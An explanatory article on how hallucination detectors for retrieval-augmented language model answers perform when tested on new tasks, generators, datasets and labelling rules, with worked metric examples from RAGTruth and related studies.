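# How hallucination detectors perform on unfamiliar domains, long contexts, multi-hop evidence and other languages

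## What a hallucination detector does and what it means to test it out of distribution

Hallucination detection means automatically checking text written by a large language model for statements the model had no basis for. Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts, and an invented date looks like a real one. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. This helps only partly, because models still add details that the passages lack and garble details that the passages contain. A hallucination detector is another system that compares the answer with the passages and flags both kinds of error.

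Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenHalDet* that researchers test most hallucination detectors on only a few datasets, drawn from a few domains and task formats, so it is unclear whether the detectors' scores carry over to other data. An out-of-distribution test checks this by running a detector on data that differ in some stated way from the data used to train or tune it.

### The task, with an example

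*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written responses in which human annotators marked the errors, includes a response to someone asking how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the retrieved passage, parents who only want to learn the sex can go as early as 17 weeks, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The passage supports the response's first claim, that parents should wait until at least 17 weeks for a scan to learn the sex. The second claim is that they should book a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures, which contradicts the passage's narrower window of 24 to 30 weeks. Both 20 and 32 appear in the passage, so a check that only matched numbers would miss the error.

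A hallucination detector generally takes a source and a response, usually along with a question, and returns a score that should rise with the risk of unsupported content in the response. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the response. The model that wrote the response is called the generator. A response is grounded (many authors say "faithful") if the source supports every claim in it.

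### Grounding, truth and the origin of the errors

Factuality, meaning truth about the world, differs from grounding. A response that repeats a mistake in its source is grounded but false. A response can also be true but ungrounded, for example if it correctly adds that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. Niu and colleagues label such additions as hallucinations, with an extra tag for details that may be true, because models often get these details wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date. This rule is stricter than many users would apply.

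*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking factuality requires some outside authority, while grounding can be checked against the evidence the generator was supposed to use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests the two in separate benchmarks, one with factual questions and no source, and another with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a request about it. A reply too vague to be wrong will pass a grounding check without being useful, so the leaderboard also disqualifies responses that dodge the request. Li and colleagues set a broader target than grounding by counting a response as correct if it agrees in meaning with a truthful answer, whether or not the input includes a source.

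Papers disagree on what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations are. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the input, as when an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it. It calls content extrinsic if the input neither supports nor refutes it. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, use "intrinsic" for errors that arise from the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for any failure to stick to the supplied context, which would make the vaccine error extrinsic. "Contradicted" and "baseless" are less ambiguous terms, and they match the two main categories that Niu and colleagues gave their annotators.

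Hallucinations can also be natural, meaning the generator produced them unprompted, or injected, meaning someone added them on purpose. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls natural errors "organic" and describes two ways to inject errors. A researcher can blank out a few words of a response and have the model refill the gaps, or instruct a model to write a wrong answer. The training data of *MiniCheck* (2024) contain a third kind, which pairs an unchanged claim with a new version of the source document that omits one of the two sentences needed to support it.

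Injecting errors saves effort because the builder assumes they already know where the errors are. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to hallucinate may not do so, and that the supposedly clean responses may contain natural errors that nobody looked for. Injected errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, in which case a good score on them overstates how well the detector works on natural errors.

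### Five families of detector

An entailment verifier takes a document and a claim and returns a score for how well the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* is a small entailment verifier that checks a long response one sentence at a time. If there are several documents, it scores the sentence against each one and keeps the highest score. The sentence passes if that score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. This procedure assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim, though a user can relax this assumption by joining documents into one input. It also assumes that each sentence makes sense on its own, but a sentence that begins with "She" often does not.

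One sentence can contain several claims. In *MiniCheck*'s example, a summary of an interview says that some airlines regard weather and labor problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, two about what the airlines argue and two about what the experts dispute. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The claim that experts dispute the weather excuse is therefore unsupported, so a detector should mark the whole sentence as unsupported.

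A token classifier works at a finer grain. Kovács and Recski combine the source, question and response into a single input of up to 4,096 tokens, and their model assigns each response token a probability of being unsupported. They merge neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans, which show the user which parts of the response were flagged. Because the input length is limited, a source that exceeds it must be truncated or processed in pieces.

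A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the response and a written instruction. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses two such models to give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response, which passes only if every claim is supported by the prompt or needs no support. It averages the two judges' scores because models tend to favour their own output. A yes-or-no verdict does not rank responses by risk, but someone with access to the judge's token probabilities can use the probability of "Yes" as a graded score.

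A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) pass the source, question and response through a model once, without generating anything, and average the hidden states of the response tokens at a middle layer into one vector $\mathbf{h}$. The probe estimates the probability of hallucination as $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b)$, where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

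Earlier probes took their hidden states from the generator. Such a probe stops working when the generator changes, and nobody outside the company can build one for a model available only through a closed interface. Rathmayr and colleagues instead take the hidden states from a separate "observer" model. Their probe needs only the text of the response, but it depends on that observer and on the template and numerical precision used in training.

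The fifth family needs no source. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) puts the same query to the generator 20 more times and compares each sentence of the original response with the new responses. In one variant, a language model judges whether each new response supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so five noes out of 20 give 0.25. The idea is that a generator will repeat what it has learned and vary what it makes up, so the method misses errors that the generator makes every time. It targets factuality and doesn't compare the response with a document, although the new responses will reflect a document if the query includes one.

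Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors need only the text, gray-box detectors also need token probabilities, and white-box detectors need internal activations. Their gray-box group includes simple methods that flag possible hallucinations where the generator gave its own words low probability. Access limits which tests are possible, since a white-box detector that depends on the generator's activations cannot be used if the user switches to a closed model.

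### What counts as one verdict

A detector can return one verdict for a whole response, return one for each sentence, or mark stretches of text, called spans. It can also judge finer units, such as single entities or atomic facts. Coarser verdicts usually follow from finer ones by a strict rule. Chen and colleagues had annotators label every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supported and supplementary sentences count as faithful, and a single contradicted or not mentioned sentence makes the whole response unfaithful.

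Under that rule, a faithful response is more likely to be wrongly flagged the longer it is. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another. A faithful response of ten sentences then has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and one of twenty sentences has a 64% chance. The verifier is equally good at single sentences in both cases, but someone who looked only at response-level scores would conclude that it had got worse.

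### The metrics, and what prevalence does to them

Hallucinated responses are the positive class here. Recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful responses that the detector flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hallucinated responses and the accuracy on faithful ones, so random guessing gets 0.5.

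Precision depends on the detector and on prevalence, the share of responses in the test set that contain a hallucination. Suppose we run a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 on two sets of 1,000 responses.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses it flags | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Faithful responses it flags | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
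| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The detector has not changed. F1 falls by a quarter of a point because the second set offers nine times as many chances for a false alarm as for a hit, and plain accuracy goes up for the same reason. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the relation is

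$$F_1=\frac{2\pi r}{\pi(1+r)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

So an F1 of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.59 on another is not by itself evidence that the detector handles the second dataset worse. Prevalence varies enough in real data to matter. Across RAGTruth, 29.1% of the question-answering responses contain a hallucination, against 68.6% of the responses in a task where models describe a business from structured data. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.45 on the first task and 0.81 on the second. A reader who has precision, recall and prevalence can calculate the false-alarm rate and redo the comparison on equal terms, which F1 alone does not allow.

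F1 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses the grounded response. Scored this way, the detector in the table would have an F1 of 0.94 at 10% prevalence instead of 0.59, even though its verdicts are the same.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three hallucinated responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two faithful ones score 0.45 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. If every score then fell by half, as might happen on unfamiliar text, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5, which used to catch two of the three hallucinations, would catch none. A detector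 can therefore keep its AUROC on new data and still be useless at its old threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues report F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 alongside AUROC for this kind of reason, and they treat F1 at a threshold chosen on the test data as an upper bound.

AUROC and balanced accuracy remain stable under a change in the prevalence of hallucinations only if the hallucinated responses in the new dataset are about as hard to recognise as before, and the faithful ones about as easy to identify as faithful. New datasets rarely guarantee that.

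Span scores usually measure how much the detector's marks overlap with the annotators'. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that both marked by the number that either marked. In the ultrasound case, the annotators' span runs from "between 20 and 32 weeks" to "for the best pictures" and is 58 characters long. A detector that marked only the first 23 characters would have an IoU of 0.40. Its character-level precision would be 1, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.57, so IoU and F1 are not interchangeable. If neither the detector nor the annotators mark anything, IoU is zero over zero, and the benchmark has to set a value by convention.

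### How test data can differ from training data

Several properties of the data can change between training and test, and each could hurt a detector in its own way.

- The domain: news and restaurant listings give way to medical or legal text, with other vocabulary and less tolerance for loose paraphrase.
- The task changes, for instance from answering questions to writing summaries, and with it the sort of mistake that generators tend to make.
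- A different generator writes the responses. Its style is new to the detector, and its errors may be rarer or subtler.
- Length, of the source or of the response. Long sources run into input limits and bury the relevant sentence; long responses accumulate false alarms.
- Evidence structure. One sentence of the source may settle a claim, or the support may lie in two or more separate statements that the detector has to combine (a multi-hop claim).
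- The language of the source, the response or both.
- The labelling rule. Under Niu and colleagues' rule a true detail that the source omits is a hallucination, and so is the inference that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi because the Wi-Fi field is blank. *The FACTS Leaderboard* exempts claims that need no grounding. A detector that learned one rule will lose points under another for verdicts that its training labels rewarded.

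Prompted judges do not fit this scheme well. They may never have been trained on hallucination labels, in which case only the prompt wording and the threshold can be out of distribution in the strict sense. Their general training data are also often undisclosed and could include the test set.

A larger difficulty is that these changes tend to occur together. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes token classifiers for further languages, including Danish and Icelandic, whose training data come from a language model that writes hallucinated answers on request. Suppose a team trains a detector on natural errors in English, tests it on a Danish set built this way, and sees its AUROC fall by 0.1. The team can't tell from that drop alone whether the cause was the language, the switch from natural to injected errors, the new task and source texts, or some combination that does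 harm only jointly.

To separate the first two, the team would need four test sets of otherwise similar material: English with natural errors, English with injected errors, Danish with natural errors, and Danish with injected errors. Natural errors in Danish would take the most work to collect, since people who read Danish have to find them. A steady score would be as hard to interpret as a drop, because injected errors that are easy to spot could offset what the detector loses in an unfamiliar language.

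## RAGTruth: detectors that learned to recognise the task

RAGTruth, the source of the ultrasound example, is one of the most popular corpora for testing hallucination detectors. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving 2,965 prompts to six generators (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The responses are split about evenly among three tasks. In question answering, the generators answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. In summarization, they condensed news articles. In data-to-text writing, they described a restaurant or nightlife business from its Yelp entry in JSON (labelled fields such as "WiFi: no") and up to three customer reviews. The inputs are short, with an average of 801 tokens and a maximum of 2,632 by Kovács and Recski's count, so RAGTruth doesn't test detectors on long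 documents.

Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response. Their agreement was 91.8% at the response level and 78.8% at the span level, and responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. Details with no basis in the source were much more common than contradictions of it.

Hallucinations are more than twice as common in the data-to-text responses as in the others, partly because the generators mishandled times and attributes in the JSON. The rate also varies by generator, from 14% for the two GPT models to 66% for Mistral. A system that could identify only a response's task or generator would therefore predict its label better than chance.

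### Three detectors scored on the corpus

LettuceDetect is a token classifier that Kovács and Recski made by fine-tuning ModernBERT on RAGTruth's training set. ModernBERT is a network that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any. The training target was 1 for response tokens inside an annotated span and 0 for other response tokens. The larger of LettuceDetect's two versions, with 396 million parameters, has a response-level F1 of 0.79 on the pooled test set, second in their comparison to a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters with 0.84. Its F1 is 0.89 for data-to-text, 0.70 for question answering and 0.60 for summarization.

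SAPLMA is a probe on the generator's own hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced it in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* as evidence that these states reveal whether a statement is true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe is a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth so that it could not succeed by memorising topics. The version in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) takes as input the hidden state of the statement's last token, from whichever of several layers works best. SAPLMA was originally designed to detect whether single statements are true, but on RAGTruth it is used to detect ungrounded responses.

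Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which adds knowledge stored during training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a generator given a source with the right answer still hallucinates when it loses what certain "copying heads" fetched from that source, and when feedforward blocks in later layers add too much stored knowledge.

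They measure the two parts separately for each response token $t$. For the external context score $E_t^{l,h}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention, average the final-layer hidden states of those tokens, and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of $t$. For the parametric knowledge score $P_t^{l}$, they convert the model's state before and after the feedforward block into two probability distributions over the vocabulary and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The hallucination score is

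$$H_t=\alpha\sum_{l\in\mathcal{F}}P_t^{l}-\beta\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{A}}E_t^{l,h},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the chosen set of feedforward blocks, $\mathcal{A}$ the chosen set of heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The response's score is the average over its tokens. A second version works on chunks of text and uses a separate embedding model to compare each chunk of the response with the source chunk that gets the most attention.

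Sun and colleagues support the hypothesis with RAGTruth's training set. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads have a higher average context score on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones. But they didn't separate the responses by task. Across the corpus, almost half of this generator's hallucinated responses are data-to-text, against an eighth of its faithful ones, so the gap in scores might partly reflect the difference between JSON and ordinary prose. They also found that adding noise to the copying heads damaged the model's predictions of faithful text more than adding noise to other heads did. This is good evidence that the copying heads matter for writing from a source, but it leaves open whether the scores can separate good from bad responses to the same task.

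### A rule that uses only the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested how well a detector could do from the task alone. Their naive classifier flags all data-to-text responses as hallucinated and no others. On the test responses of Llama 2 7B, it has an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.7325 for the token version of ReDeEP and 0.746 for the chunk version.

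The 0.712 follows from counts. The test set has 150 responses by this generator for each task. Some classifiers flagged every response in a task, so their precision equals the share of responses that contain hallucinations. Those precisions are 0.8200, 0.3467 and 0.3400, which give the following numbers.

| Task | Hallucinated | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
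| Summarization | 51 | 99 |
| All | 226 | 224 |

The rule's recall (its true-positive rate) is $r=123/226=0.544$, and its false-alarm rate is $f=27/224=0.121$. Since it gives only two scores, a pair of responses counts as correct if the hallucinated one is flagged and the faithful one is not, and as half correct if both get the same score:

$$\text{AUROC}=r(1-f)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[rf+(1-r)(1-f)\big]=\frac{1+r-f}{2}=0.712.$$

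The same counts reproduce the rule's published correlation with the labels, 0.449, which is higher than the correlations for the two versions of ReDeEP (0.398 and 0.420). Repeating the calculation requires the test counts, because Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 35% of its question-answering responses in the test set but 52% over the whole corpus.

The result is similar for other generators. On Llama 2 13B the rule has an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.803 for SAPLMA and 0.818 for token-level ReDeEP.

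Dubanowska and colleagues also confirmed that the generator's activations reveal the task. A logistic regression on the last token's final-layer activations identified the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0. This shows only that a probe could use the task as a shortcut. Scoring detectors one task at a time gives better evidence that they benefit from this shortcut.

| ReDeEP (token), AUROC | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization | Pooled |
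|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

In every row the pooled score is higher than all three task scores. This can happen because a pooled AUROC also counts pairs of responses from different tasks. For Llama 2 7B there are 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of a hallucinated and a faithful response, and 73% of them cross tasks. We can calculate from the counts and the AUROCs in the table that ReDeEP puts about 80% of the cross-task pairs in the right order but only 55% of the same-task pairs, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. For the naive rule, the figures are 79% and 50%. The same-task figure is the one that matters to a company whose system only answers questions, because it will never need to rank an answer against a restaurant description.

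The AUROC of 0.395 isn't enough to show that ReDeEP is systematically wrong about data-to-text, because with only 27 faithful responses, a useless detector's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.06. F1 obscures how poorly ReDeEP does on this task. Its F1 is 0.77, but flagging all 150 responses would have given 0.90. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 92 of the 123 hallucinated responses and 24 of the 27 faithful ones.

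Supervised probes also score higher when the tasks are pooled. On Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA's AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.60 on each task and 0.75 overall. A plain logistic regression on the activations reaches 0.64 to 0.69 on each task and 0.80 overall, and it beats ReDeEP on all three tasks. Some of these figures may be inflated, because the study reports the best layer for each probe.

Activations do seem to carry some information about hallucination within a task. SAPLMA reaches 0.89 on Mistral's question-answering responses, and the logistic regression reaches 0.88 on Llama 3 8B's. Each score covers a single task, so neither can come from telling the tasks apart. But both probes are far weaker on data-to-text (0.58 and 0.50), so a good score on one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

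### The same check on LettuceDetect

Dubanowska and colleagues tested only detectors that use internal activations. Their check works just as well on text-only detectors such as LettuceDetect, which had the JSON in its input throughout training.

The full test set has 900 responses per task, 150 from each generator. LettuceDetect's published precision and recall are consistent with 160 hallucinated responses in question answering, 579 in data-to-text and 204 in summarization. On those counts, the naive rule has a pooled F1 of 0.63, well below LettuceDetect's 0.79 but the same as the GPT-4-turbo judge that Niu and colleagues tested. That judge appears to have flagged all 900 data-to-text responses, since its recall there was 100% and its precision equalled the share of responses that were hallucinated.

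We can also use the counts to calculate LettuceDetect's false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy on each task. Its balanced accuracy is clearly better than the 0.5 that knowing only the task would give. However, each task still mixes responses from six generators, which hallucinate at very different rates. The last row of the table shows how well a second naive rule would do across the whole corpus if it flagged every response from Llama 2 or Mistral and none from the GPT models.

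| | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, recall | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| LettuceDetect, false-alarm rate | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| LettuceDetect, balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Generator rule, balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The comparison is rough, because the whole corpus and the test set have different hallucination rates. Still, a detector could achieve most of LettuceDetect's score on data-to-text by recognising which model wrote the text. We don't know whether LettuceDetect does this, but its ability to mark the right spans (a pooled span-level F1 of 0.59) suggests that it doesn't rely on style alone. Separate scores for each generator would help show how much it relies on style. Results for ReDeEP and SAPLMA don't have this problem, because researchers score them on one generator at a time.

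### Moving the detectors to other datasets

A detector that has learned to recognise the task should fail where the task no longer predicts the label. Sun and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. They also tested on Dolly (AC), a set of summaries, answers and extracted information where the source text is accurate. Across three generators, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.50 to 0.61 on Dolly.

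ReDeEP has no large network to train, but its performance depends on hyperparameters, settings that researchers tune on a particular dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues swapped these settings between datasets, using Llama 3 8B. ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly, but fell to 0.50, which is chance, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The size of the drop is quite uncertain because the published recall and F1 are consistent with a test set of only 38 hallucinated responses.

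In the other direction, ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth falls only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, under the Dolly settings. However, this score is pooled, and the naive rule gets 0.71 or 0.73 for the same generator (the study's tables give both values). ReDeEP may therefore have kept little beyond its ability to separate the tasks.

For the probes, the new dataset was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Dubanowska and colleagues had each generator answer the questions, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged the answers against the reference answers. These are the AUROCs on SQuAD for Llama 2 7B:

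| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The logistic regression and the random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) lost nearly all of their performance. SAPLMA caught every hallucinated answer, but only by flagging almost all of the answers. ReDeEP was already near chance with settings tuned on SQuAD, and its AUROC is identical in both columns. On this evidence, it doesn't work on SQuAD at all, so the test can't show whether it transfers. Probes trained on SQuAD did no better on RAGTruth, where the logistic regression's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.54.

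The study also tested probes across tasks within RAGTruth. A logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. The drop was smaller than these scores suggest, since the same probe had only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task. Its own-task scores were low because the researchers had fixed the layer that gave the best pooled score. SAPLMA's scores were erratic. It reached 0.65 on data-to-text after training on summaries, but only 0.53 after training on data-to-text itself.

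One reason to be careful with the claim in the study's abstract that out-of-distribution generalization is "currently out of reach" is that moving to SQuAD changes the answers, the source texts and the labelling method all at once. A model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with a reference, while people labelled the RAGTruth responses by comparing them with the source. A probe could therefore fail because "hallucination" means something different in the two datasets.

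The other caveat concerns the metric. In the Llama 2 7B tables, the logistic regression's AUROC is almost always within about 0.01 of its recall. This would happen if both figures were computed from yes-or-no verdicts and averaged over the two classes, which would make the "AUROC" balanced accuracy. In that case, a probe whose scores all rose on SQuAD but kept their order could look random, even though a new threshold would fix it. The overall finding probably holds, because SAPLMA also ended up near chance and its figures don't show this pattern. But the study may overstate how much performance the simple probes lost.

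Dubanowska and colleagues also did not test probes on a separate observer model, entailment verifiers or token classifiers. They acknowledge that some methods may transfer between particular pairs of datasets, or work for a narrower definition of hallucination.

### What the study recommends

Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame RAGTruth for the problem. Niu and colleagues reported their results by task from the start, as did Kovács and Recski. The problem arose when later papers reported only a pooled score, which reflects both how well a detector identifies hallucinated responses and how well it recognises the type of response, which is much easier.

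Their guidelines begin with a precise definition of hallucination, because it is hard to design a detector without one. Researchers should then compare any new detector with simple linear probes and with naive rules based on features of the dataset. They should also train or tune the detector on one dataset and test it on another. This applies even to supposedly unsupervised methods like ReDeEP, because someone has to choose the hyperparameters.

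Another recommendation is to check that a detector handles basic logic, such as negation, correctly. A probe that tracks truth should give opposite labels to a sentence and its negation. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences contained negations.

Finally, a detector should identify which part of a response is wrong. Recognising the task doesn't help with this, because the task doesn't show which words are wrong. RAGTruth's span labels make this ability testable, but Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no one who had tested a purely activation-based detector this way. They also suggest setting aside general detectors for now and working on narrower problems, such as whether the model has learned about a given person or place.

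### Labels that the annotators missed

Scoring by task doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and RAGTruth's labels seem to miss many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated 2,675 responses from the RAGTruth test set to create RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model flagged the 1,546 responses where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these and discussed their disagreements.

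They found at least one hallucination in each of 676 responses that the original annotators had left unmarked. They count 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as before, which would raise the prevalence from about 35% to about 59%, and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. In an earlier project, RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans in 408 answers and summaries rose from 86 to 865, an even larger increase.

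Many of the missed errors are small. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changes "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". The largest group, 39% of the new spans, is generalizations that go beyond the source. High agreement between the original annotators did not show that they had caught every error, since two people who overlook the same error still agree.

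On the new labels, LettuceDetect has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the larger version on the original labels. Some of its apparent false alarms were evidently correct, but it also misses many errors of a kind that was not marked in its training data. Its F1 is 0.68, lower than the roughly 0.74 that a detector would get by flagging everything.

RAGTruth-Enhance also has weaknesses. Yu and colleagues built it while developing a detector that uses a language model as its judge, and that detector has the best F1 on it (0.85). They also used a language model to choose which labels to review, and checked only 70 of the cases where its label matched the original annotation. Errors missed by both the model and the first annotators will mostly remain, and the selection may favour detectors that catch the same errors as the model.

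The new labels could also change the naive rule's score. Only 321 of the 900 data-to-text responses were originally unmarked, so at least 355 of the 676 newly marked responses must be answers or summaries. The rule would miss all of those, but it would raise fewer false alarms on data-to-text. Calculating the net effect would require the new counts for each task.

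## Probes that transfer in part: new generators, new tasks, new domains

The probes that fell to chance on SQuAD were tested with new source texts, new answers and a new labelling method all at once. Other studies changed fewer things at once, and some of their probes kept most of their performance. The most detailed of these studies covers the Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues, which uses a separate observer model and can therefore score any generator's output.

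### How the Grounding Probe works

Rathmayr and colleagues tried four models as observers: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They kept the observer's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, using RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses. A response counts as hallucinated if the annotators marked any span in it. Scoring a response takes five steps.

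1. The observer reads the retrieved passages, the question and the response as one text, in that order.
2. The probe discards the hidden states of the passages and the question. These are identical for a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same prompt, so they can't help to tell the two apart.
3. It averages the hidden states of the response tokens at one layer, just past the middle of the network. This gives a vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
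4. It rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, then projects the vector onto 512 principal components, the directions along which the training vectors vary most.
5. A logistic regression turns the 512 values into a probability of hallucination.

The averaging and the choice of layer both affect performance. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, this method without the projection had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on the observer. Reading only the second-to-last token lowered the range to 0.63–0.70, and averaging at the final layer lowered it to 0.67–0.74.

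The projection matters because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise 15,090 examples. Without it, the probe on the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on the test data. With 512 components, the test score rose to 0.894, and the gap between training and test across the four observers shrank from between 0.087 and 0.202 to between 0.009 and 0.013. When Rathmayr and colleagues skipped the projection and instead used a stronger penalty on large weights, tuned on the training data, the test AUROC was between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly better than with the projection. So the probe needs some limit on its capacity, but which kind matters little. Other probes on raw activations may have performed poorly partly because they lacked such a limit.

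### Results on RAGTruth

With the projection, the probe's AUROC on the RAGTruth test set is between 0.879 and 0.894 across the four observers, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect. Asking the same observers whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because all four observers got the same untuned prompt, and a score below 0.5 suggests that the prompt didn't suit the model.

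These scores pool all three tasks, which is risky, as the naive task rule showed. The largest observer's AUROC is 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summarization, so recognising the task explains little of its performance. Response length doesn't explain much either, because the AUROC is still 0.881 when only responses of similar length are compared. But each task score mixes six generators, and each generator score mixes three tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report a score for every combination of task and generator, which would rule out both shortcuts together.

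They also used the test set to make some choices, including the number of components and the weight for averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's. In total, they scored about 944 configurations on it. The averaged score has an AUROC of 0.924. They estimate that neither choice added much. Using 512 components instead of 256 gained at most 0.007, and equal weights would have lowered the averaged score's AUROC by 0.0004 and its F1 by 0.016. They picked the layer using only training data.

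### Responses from an unseen generator

One probe is used for all six of RAGTruth's generators, but it was trained on responses from all of them. To test it on an unfamiliar generator, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it with each generator left out in turn. In the simplest version, the average AUROC on the left-out generator was 0.002 to 0.004 higher than when the probe had trained on that generator's responses.

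That version leaked test prompts into the training data, because RAGTruth gives every prompt to all six generators and the training data still contained the five other responses to each test prompt. After the researchers removed those too, leaving out a generator lowered the AUROC by 0.003 on average, with an interval from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013. They conclude that an unseen generator lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

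This bound may not hold for today's generators. Three of the six generators are versions of Llama 2 and two are GPT models, so only Mistral was tested without a related model in the training data. All six date from 2023, and newer models may make rarer and subtler errors. The probe is weakest on the two GPT models, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, even though it trained on both. How hard a generator's errors are to spot seems to matter more than whether the probe trained on that generator.

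### Good rankings and poor verdicts

The two GPT models hallucinate in about 10% of their responses, compared with 35% across the test set. On their responses, the probe's F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 is about 0.40, compared with 0.763 overall. If the probe caught 30 of GPT-4's 42 hallucinated responses, an F1 of 0.40 would mean it also flagged about 76 faithful ones.

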